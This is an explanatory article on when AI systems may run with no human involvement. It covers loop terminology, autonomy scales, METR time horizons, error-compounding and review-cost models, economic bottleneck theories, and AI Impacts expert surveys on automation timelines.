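# When AI will be deployed without human involvement, and why near-term AI still depends on people

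## What counts as fully autonomous, and what counts as deployed

Fully autonomous deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) means practical use in which no person approves, monitors, corrects or routinely reviews a system's work on a task. Most AI in use today does not meet this definition. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now help to write software, deal with customers and carry out research, but people usually choose the work, monitor it or check the result. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, includes a statement from work published in 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

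Estimates of how long people will stay involved differ partly because the terms are defined differently. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) warned in *Six milestones for AI automation* that changing the definition can double or triple the central estimate for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

### One bug, five arrangements

Suppose an online shop's checkout page charges some customers twice. A person or an AI system has to find the fault in the code, fix it, test the fix and release it to the live site.

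A programmer can do all of this and use AI only for advice, pasting the error message into a chatbot and reading the suggestions. Or the programmer can give the work to an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. With cautious settings, the agent waits for the programmer to approve each command. With looser settings, it works without approval while the programmer watches, ready to stop it. The programmer might instead do something else, return to a finished change, and read it before deciding whether to release it. In the last arrangement, monitoring software detects the double charges and starts the agent, the agent fixes the code and releases the fix, and no one reviews it then or in a routine check later.

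A programmer who must approve every command before the system goes on is a human in the loop. If the system proceeds by itself while the programmer watches and can step in, the programmer is a human on the loop. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) defines the on-the-loop supervisor as someone who decides when to step in, without waiting for a request from the system. An intervention is any point at which a person corrects, redirects, answers or stops the agent.

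*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" through several fields, each of which gives the person a different role. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, people's responses are used for further training. A programmer who clicks "approve" may be doing all three at once.

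Reviewing only the finished change is harder to label. The programmer takes no part in the intermediate steps, but the repair cannot reach customers without a human decision, so by the definition above a human is in the loop at one point, the release. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles, instead counts confirming "an otherwise autonomous process" as an on-the-loop role. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses "out of the loop" loosely, applying it to an agent that acts alone with occasional guidance, which is not full autonomy in the strict sense. Under either label for the review of finished work, a company that reads every repair before release has not deployed a fully autonomous system.

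Only the arrangement with nobody present counts as fully autonomous. Someone still had to set up the agent and give it access to the code, and someone will investigate if the checkout page fails, but the agent is still autonomous because the definition covers only the running of the task. If someone reads one repair in fifty each week, the agent is not fully autonomous, because that is routine review. An agent that repairs a copy of the shop's software in a sealed test environment may work entirely alone, but it isn't deployed, because nobody is relying on the result.

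Working setups often mix these arrangements from one step to the next. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines a public collection of "loops", standing instructions that keep a coding agent working until it meets some condition, and finds that 36 percent include human approval. The approvals are concentrated on actions that destroy data, affect live systems, spend money or reach outsiders. The checkout agent might therefore read logs and run tests freely but need a person's approval to release the repair or refund a customer. The other 64 percent of loops are not necessarily fully autonomous, since a person may still watch them or read what they produce.

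### Ladders of automation

Engineers graded how people and machines divide work long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, where a person supervises a machine that does part of the work by itself. The report includes a ten-level scale of automation, which runs from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person.

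A single ladder of automation levels can't adequately describe a system that is highly automatic in some respects and barely automatic in others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The checkout agent could collect the error logs and diagnose the fault without help, then offer the programmer a choice of two repairs, but have no permission to release either. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add the new task of coordinating with the machine.

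*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's remaining role. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help when needed. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't clear, such as a missing password, or needs consent for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

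Feng and colleagues apply all five levels to the same request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. The collaborator edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis themselves. The approver supplies a key for an analysis tool and confirms the report's format, while the observer only receives the finished report. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, also uses this scale.

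Practitioners have made their own scales of autonomy. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) described six levels for coding agents, numbered 0 to 5. At level 5, a manager agent picks up new issues, assigns them to other agents, checks their output and refers only the exceptions to people. The table matches each of the five ways of fixing the checkout bug to the nearest role and coding level, though some of the matches are rough.

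| Arrangement for the bug | Term | Nearest user role | Nearest coding level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person does the work with AI advice | None of the loop terms | Operator | 0, assist |
| The person approves each command | Human in the loop | Operator | 1, supervised action |
| The person watches and can interrupt | Human on the loop | Collaborator or consultant | 2, scoped task delegation |
| The person reviews only the result | Human in the loop, at release | Approver | 3, goal-driven autonomy |
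| No person is involved | Fully autonomous deployment | Observer, if nobody is in fact observing | None |

Neither scale quite reaches the last row. An observer who reads the logs every day is monitoring the work, and at Osmani's level 5, difficult cases still go to a human. So a product can be at the top of a published scale even though people work with it every day.

It is also unclear how best to measure an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding human involvement round by round until it reaches a chosen pass rate. The least involvement it needs to reach that rate determines its level. This is slightly at odds with their view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because the procedure measures how much help an agent needs, and a designer may require much more human involvement than that.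 *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead scores the code that runs the agent, based on the impact the agent's actions can have and the oversight the code provides for. This takes fewer resources and is less risky than running the agent, but inspecting code cannot establish whether the person approving an action reads anything first.

### Three dates for the same task

A forecast of when "AI will fix software bugs" could refer to any of three dates: when an AI agent becomes able to fix them by itself at an acceptable success rate, when firms start using AI to fix them, or when firms start doing so with no person involved.

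People can use AI for a task before it can do the task alone. Programmers took suggestions from AI well before any agent could repair a program by itself, because a partial repair is still useful. Use can also come long after AI becomes capable. *What will be left for us to work on?* divides the path into better models, products that make the models useful, early adoption, and a longer adaptation in which work changes. In software engineering, the decisive products were coding agents. Early adopters tried "vibe coding", describing what they wanted and largely trusting the code they got back. They found it a poor way to build production software and moved to more careful methods. In the process, they learned where they still had to be involved.

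When AI starts running without people depends on human choices as well as on the AI's ability. Feng and colleagues point out that a capable agent has little autonomy if its designers make it consult the user before each action, while a fairly weak one can run by itself on simple, well-bounded work. A firm may remove a human reviewer too early, or may keep one who is no longer needed because a rule requires it or because the firm cannot tell that the need has gone. Evidence that a company runs a system unattended therefore does not establish that the system was ready.

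### A task and the job around it

An agent can complete a task autonomously and still depend on people for the rest of the job. Even if the checkout agent repairs double charges with nobody present, someone has to decide that this bug matters more than the slow search page, find out from the payments company what its new contract allows, and tell the customers. Osmani notes that a good day of engineering involves several of the six levels, and that the engineer moves between them even within one task. There is therefore no single answer to whether programming is autonomous yet.

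Tests of isolated tasks can hide this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after the benchmark's release, but AI's economic effects remained small. The example shows that matching experts on samples of their work was not enough to displace them quickly. It does not prove that jobs contain something the tasks leave out, because slow adoption could account for some of the gap.

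### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's thresholds apply to a whole sector of the economy, such as farming or AI research, rather than to individual tasks. They depend on what would happen to the sector's output if it lost all its people, or all its machines.

A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone would make at least some progress, however slow and wasteful. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. If *Y* is the sector's output with people and machines together, *M* is the machines' output alone, and *P* is the people's output alone, then adequacy is *M* > 0, parity is *M* > *P*, and supremacy is *M* > *Y*.

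Farming shows that machines can greatly increase output without being autonomous. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90 percent if farmers had to give up tractors, tillers and other machines. If the people vanished instead, the tractors would stand idle and yields would fall by 100 percent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because people and machines are complements, each making the other more productive. So *P* is less than a tenth of *Y*, and *M* is zero. By this measure, modern agriculture has not reached even adequacy. The same reasoning applies to reports that AI has made programmers several times faster, because they compare *Y* with *P* and don't measure *M*.

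Chess is at the fully autonomous end of the range. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone, because a human partner adds cost and can do no better than defer to the machine on every move.

In April 2026 Cotra thought AI agents were probably still short of adequacy at AI research, though close to it. Cotra expected that if teams of agents replaced all the human researchers, the agents would likely get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Cotra was not sure of this, and thought people may not notice when agents reach adequacy, because nobody would test it by handing research over to agents that could only just manage it.

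None of the thresholds is a date of deployment. At adequacy, removing people would be ruinous. At parity, people would probably still be better than AI at many important subtasks, and a sector that dropped them would lose output. Even Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation" of AI research allowed for a loss, since it required only that progress at the leading company slow by less than 25 percent if all its technical staff left. At supremacy, people become a net burden. But a single firm might switch to AI alone sooner. If payroll were 30 percent of its costs, it could accept a 10 percent fall in output and still come out ahead, provided it could tolerate the AI's mistakes.

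### Time horizons and median forecasts

Much of the evidence about what AI can do alone uses time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers estimate how long human experts take on each task, mostly by timing them, then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

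A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the AI runs. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. An AI with a two-hour horizon can also have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

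A horizon is a poor guide to how much work one can safely hand over to AI. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than employees who know the code. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) added that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, far above the 50 percent used for the horizon. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation. If people intervene half as often, each intervention may take longer, because the remaining failures are more complicated. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving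 rapidly*, described such capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

Forecasts of autonomy mostly come as medians. A group's median forecast is the middle one, with half the answers earlier and half later. One person's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50 percent time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a median of 24 hours for that forecast, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. The range of a forecast matters as much as its median, because a group whose answers all lie between 2033 and 2037 can have the same median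 as a group whose answers range from next year to never.

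## Arguments for why people stay involved, and the replies

An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours fails about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, so few firms would let it do tasks of that length unattended. It could run unattended on shorter tasks, but how much shorter depends on how errors build up over a task and how much damage an error does.

### Errors compound

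If nobody corrects its mistakes, an agent that gets each step of a task right with probability *p* completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time per step completes a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The formula assumes that a mistake at any step ruins the result and that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step.

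In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied this idea to METR's tests. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at another success rate *q* is the 50 percent horizon multiplied by ln *q* / ln 0.5. A 50 percent horizon of 16 hours therefore implies an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 14 minutes.

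If horizons double every seven months, the rate METR had found by early 2025, the model implies that the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50 percent horizon does, and the 99 percent horizon about four years after. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about two more years. Faster doubling would shorten these waits in proportion.

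Later evidence on the constant failure rate is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 agent runs on tasks of varying length. A geometric decline in success (the *p*ⁿ pattern) fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until a critical length and then dropped sharply. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. Its shape parameter, *k*, is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. *k* was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. This convinced Ord to abandon the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

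For a given 50 percent horizon, a falling failure rate makes short tasks riskier because more of the failures come early. The table applies both curves to a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with a falling rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
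| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

The bottom row is the most relevant to unattended work and the least certain. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

The falling failure rate may be an illusion. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show whether failure becomes less likely as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its average success rate drops by 28 percent over the first hour of task length, but by only 7 percent from ten hours to eleven. The drop shrinks because nearly all the successes at ten hours are on the easier kind of task, even though the failure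 rate within each kind stays constant.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through a chain of simple sums, each using the previous answer. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them right in only 573. A second model showed a larger gap on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Most of Qwen3-8B's extra errors came from having longer lists of numbers to read. These artificial sums are very different from office work, but they show that multiplying success rates from short tasks can overstate the chance of completing a long one.

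Checkpoints can make an agent much more likely to complete a long task correctly. Suppose someone checks the work after every ten steps and sends back any block that contains an error, and the agent gets one retry per block. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the agent gets a block right about 90 percent of the time. The retries raise its chance of completing all 100 steps correctly from 37 to 91 percent, for about a tenth more work. If the checker notices only 80 percent of the bad blocks, the chance is 76 percent. These figures assume that the checker never rejects good work and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. The second assumption fails if the agent has misunderstood the task. When Zhao restarted the 48-step chain halfway from the correct value, the error rate in the second half fell to about the level of a short task, but in real work somebody or something has to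 establish that correct value.

An agent can also check its own work, though. One that is repairing an online shop can run the shop's tests after each change and undo whatever breaks them. If it finds and repairs 90 percent of its mistakes, an error rate of 1 percent per step falls to an effective 0.1 percent, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares 63 failed runs by an older and a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while the older one more often repeated actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback. Compounding errors are therefore a good reason to keep a person involved mainly when the agent can't tell that an intermediate result is wrong.

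### Review can be worth its cost

An agent that is usually right may still need a reviewer if its rare errors are expensive. Let *e* be the chance that a piece of work contains an error, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, *c* the cost of a review and *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Without review, the expected loss is *eL*. With review, the firm pays *c* and still expects to lose *e*(1 − *d*)*L* from the errors the reviewer misses. Review pays when

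*c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L* < *eL*, which simplifies to *e* > *c*/(*dL*).

If a review costs $10, the reviewer catches 80 percent of errors and each error costs $500, the break-even error rate is 10/(0.8 × 500), or 2.5 percent. At an error rate of 5 percent, a $10 review prevents $20 in losses on average. At 1 percent it prevents only $4, so the firm would do better to skip the review and accept the occasional error.

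The break-even error rate falls as errors become more expensive. If an error costs $1 million and nothing else changes, review is worth its cost unless the agent makes fewer than one error in 80,000. A careless reviewer who catches only 20 percent of the $500 errors is worth paying only if the error rate is above 10 percent. The formula leaves out the cost of fixing what the reviewer finds. If each repair costs $100, catching an error saves $400 instead of $500, and the original threshold rises to about 3.1 percent.

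Combined with Ord's original model, the formula gives a limit on how long a task can be and still go unreviewed. An agent with a constant failure rate and a 16-hour half-life reaches the break-even failure rate of 2.5 percent on a task of about 35 minutes. If reviews and errors cost the same whatever the task, the firm should review only tasks longer than that. When the half-life doubles, so does the limit. Longer tasks usually cost more to review, but their errors also cost more, and if both costs grow in proportion, the break-even rate stays at 2.5 percent.

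The value of a review also depends on where in the process it happens. Suppose an agent carries out ten steps, each with a 0.5 percent chance of an error that would cost $500. Reviewing each step for $10 wastes money, because 0.5 percent is below the threshold. But the chance of at least one error across all ten steps is almost 5 percent, so a single $10 review at the end is worthwhile. People may therefore stop checking individual steps and review only the finished work.

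Some evidence on how firms divide work fits this pattern. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps that people do by hand, do with AI's help, or leave to AI in unbroken "chains". In the paper's data, AI is more likely to perform a step if it also performs the neighbouring ones, and AI use is lower in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered. This suggests that handing work back and forth adds to firms' costs, and that a firm might give AI a step that a person does better because the steps on either side are already automated.

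Human review becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer, and AI review can bring forward the point at which it stops being worth the money. Suppose an agent makes errors in 5 percent of its work and an AI reviewer catches 60 percent of them, at 50 cents per review. Only 2 percent of the work now contains an error, which is below the 2.5 percent at which a $10 human review pays for itself. The human reviewer would catch 80 percent of errors, more than the AI reviewer, but is no longer worth the money. This depends on the AI reviewer making different mistakes from the agent. If the two tend to miss the same errors and the reviewer catches only 20 percent of them, 4 percent of the work is still wrong and human review still pays for itself.

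The firm also has to know the agent's error rate, and measuring it takes human work. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 2.5 percent, someone with a reliable way to spot errors would have to check about 120 pieces of work and find none. For the $1 million error, where the threshold is one in 80,000, they would have to check about 240,000 and find none. When mistakes are that costly, an agent may be safe enough to leave alone long before anyone can show that it is. The firm may also keep checking samples because changes in the agent or its work may make the old results unreliable, and a deployment with that routine review is not fully autonomous.

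### The slowest part sets the pace

Suppose a software project takes 100 days, 90 for programming and 10 for deciding what to build and getting people to agree to it. If AI makes the programming instant, the project still takes 10 days, so automating 90 percent of the work makes it only ten times faster, however good the AI is. In general, if a share *f* of the time falls to zero, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). This is a case of Amdahl's law, from computer engineering.

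Economists call the remaining parts weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers do the calculations, but people still choose which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put a size on the effect. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

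(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise the total by about 2 percent if *σ* is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in all the work that a person could do remotely on a computer, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

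The result depends heavily on *σ*. At 0.75, the same automation of computer work would more than triple output. The model's historical estimates are also rough, since Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines had taken over each year by querying ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". The calculation concerns economic output, so it does not directly give the amount of human work left, but it does show why a firm with superb AI could still have to wait for people to do their part of the work.

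Weak links can also make the remaining human work more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer explained this in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In O-ring production, the value of the output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks.

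Suppose a worker splits the day evenly between two tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend twice as long on the other and do it twice as well. Total output rises as long as the machine does its task more than half as well as the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism, and it means that partial automation can raise a worker's pay. The assumption that quality keeps rising with time is strong, since another four hours on a finished contract may not improve it.

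In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can spend more time on strategy. The same change could also reduce the number of lawyers employed if clients do not buy more legal services. That number does not affect the timing of full autonomy, because a firm that goes from ten lawyers to one still has a person involved in the work.

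One weakness of the bottleneck argument is that the bottleneck may not be a person. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's work, lists land, natural resources, and organisational and political change among the limits on growth. A factory short of electricity, for example, has a weak link that hiring people won't fix. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this argument against Jones. It predicts that robots will do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that the weak links after that will mostly be things like energy. The prediction relies on extending the trend in AI's time horizons from software to physical work, which is a large step.

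The other weak point is that the human share of the work can shrink to nothing, perhaps abruptly. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. At the first firm, the job includes 19 other tasks that only people can do, so the firm must still employ the worker. At the second, the task is the last one left for the worker, so automating it saves the whole wage. Firms therefore gain most from automating the final human task, and a worker whose value has risen steadily may suddenly become unnecessary. In the slides for a talk on the same subject, Jones contrasts radiologists, who do much besides reading scans, with Uber drivers, whose tasks AI could take over completely.

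In chess, people remained useful partners to computers for about 17 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Coey (2026), the best human players with AI assistance outperformed both the best AI and the best unaided humans from 2005 to around 2014. After that, the human contribution faded to nothing.

Chess is an unusually easy case for full automation. The rules and the goal never change, losing does little harm, and computers can play millions of games against each other to measure how good they are. Coey's simple model of work has two kinds of task: those AI can do, and bottleneck tasks, such as working out what customers want. Output is limited by whichever kind is in shorter supply. Choosing a chess move involves only the first kind, while running a company involves both. The history of chess therefore shows that the value of human help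 can fall to zero, but we can't use it to predict when that will happen elsewhere.

### People hold goals and knowledge that nobody has written down

Suppose the agent repairing the online shop stops the double charges by blocking any order that repeats one the same customer placed less than a minute earlier. The repair passes every test. But the shop's staff know something they have never needed to write down, which is that a local café chain often places two identical orders in quick succession, one for each branch. The repair now blocks the second order.

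People cannot write down all their preferences and local knowledge in advance. A complete description would have to cover every situation that might arise, and people often discover what they want only when they see a result they dislike. Circumstances also change, and some of an organisation's knowledge exists only in conversations. The failed runs in METR's 2025 study support this, since agents had difficulty when they needed to look for relevant information. The difference in speed between newcomers and employees who know the code gives some idea of how much local knowledge helps.

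But unwritten knowledge often leaves traces in records. The shop's order history would show pairs of identical orders going to two addresses, and an agent that searched it before changing the checkout page could find the café chain by itself. An agent could also learn from old support messages, from repairs that programmers rejected, and from corrections to its own earlier work. Its knowledge only has to be good enough that the remaining mistakes cost less than preventing them would.

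The formula for review also applies to questions. Suppose interrupting someone costs $10, a wrong guess costs $500, and the answer always settles the matter. The agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above 2 percent. As it learns how the shop works, it will need to ask about fewer decisions. This works only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty. The agent that blocked the café's orders detected none, so it would not have asked.

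Goals are harder to learn than facts, because past data may not contain the answer. For example, a shop owner may have to choose between charging a few customers twice and turning away a few genuine orders. An agent could estimate the sales lost in each case, but the owner may care more about the shop's reputation than about this month's income, and may never have had to choose between the two. The agent can predict the owner's choice, but the owner is still entitled to overrule the prediction if it is wrong.

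However, the owner could decide the priorities once, when setting up the agent, and then leave it to run without being present for each repair. That would still be full autonomy, whereas answering the agent's questions during a task would not. The argument from unwritten goals is therefore a strong case that people will go on deciding what AI is for, but a weaker case that they will have to take part while the work is being done.

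### A delay or a lasting role

Compounding errors and the value of review are reasons to expect only a delay before AI is deployed without human involvement. Both depend on error rates, which can fall, and neither depends on a check that only a person could ever do. The delay will be short for cheap, easily tested work and may be very long where one mistake can cost millions and evidence of reliability builds up slowly.

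The bottleneck argument predicts a lasting human role only if machines can never do some essential task. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities: people keep a few percent of tasks forever, machines eventually take over all of them, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years, so growth figures could not be used until then to tell whether the human role is permanent. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the paths separate before 2060.

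Even if an economy is moving toward full automation, people could keep doing some tasks for a long time. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which AI improves by learning from data, and derive the conditions under which the economy becomes partly or fully automated. In the fully automated case, the share of tasks that people do eventually declines as a power law, which is much slower than exponential decay. With an exponent of 1, for example, a share of 20 percent after 10 years would fall to 10 percent after 20 years and 5 percent after 40.

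Unwritten goals give people a lasting role in choosing what AI should do, and the law may require someone to answer for the results however good the AI becomes. People may also keep work that doesn't involve supervising machines. Fortune (2026) describes a Yale economist's paper in which computing power is scarce and goes to the work most important for growth, leaving people with jobs not worth automating. Jones suggests that audiences may go on valuing art, music and sport because people perform them. People still hold chess tournaments for human players, for example, even though computers play far better than any grandmaster.

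## Surveys of experts

The arguments for a human role don't show how long it will last. One way to estimate that is to ask people who study or build AI. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, asks the same people new questions about once a month. Most of the resulting dates are for when AI will be able to do something, and few are for when it will be used without people.

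### How answers become a date

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, because a single date would hide the respondent's uncertainty. For example, someone who thinks a milestone is equally likely to come before or after 2045 may also see a 10 percent chance of it by 2030. Half the respondents receive fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have each chance of being feasible. The other half receive fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the probability that the milestone will be feasible within each.

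*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) fitted a smooth, rising curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent.

The date when researchers' average probability for a milestone reaches 50 percent can differ from the median forecast. Suppose three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 2, 10 and 90 percent. The average is 34 percent, but the median is 10. Averaging the years would be worse, because a few people give enormous numbers. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for full automation of labor to become 50 percent likely, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000.

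The two versions of the question produce different curves, although they should produce the same one. In the 2023 survey, an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among respondents who supplied years and 34 years away among those who supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. Their published dates combine the two versions, so a survey that used only one could have reported a noticeably different date from the same people.

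### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues answered an AI Impacts survey that assigned questions at random. One group of 1,714 estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another 774 answers concerned full automation of labor, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for that was a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116.

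The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job too, or will soon be able to. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, which was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The averaging method did not create this result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and listed respondents' original answers. The table shows the medians.

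| What respondents had to supply | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within the longest period | 50% (40 years) | 10% (50 years) |

Differences in the instructions and earlier questions may explain part of the gap. Respondents who gave dates for high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others were not, so they may have allowed for wars or other disasters. They had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The hardest task matters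 just as much for high-level machine intelligence, but respondents asked about it didn't have to think of that task before answering.

Respondents to the second question may also have been partly forecasting adoption. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but a question about automating a whole job may still bring to mind employers, laws and customers. Even specialists can read the question that way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording. The data cannot show how many respondents made the same mistake, but if many did, some of the 69 years would be a forecast of slow adoption.

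Neither date forecasts when people will stop being involved. Both definitions leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, with jury service as the example. Firms may also keep human reviewers longer than they need them.

Respondents also disagreed more than the 2116 date suggests. When asked about 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found, one large group thought full automation of labor by then was almost impossible and another thought it almost certain. The average passes 50 percent in 2116 because it lies between these groups, and it could do so even if few researchers believed in that date. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the average does not reach 80 percent until 2843.

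Adamczewski's summary combines the two questions and uses the median probability for each year, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. But Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean, and the combined curve hides the difference between the questions. The spread of opinion is probably more informative. A quarter of respondents put the chance by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent.

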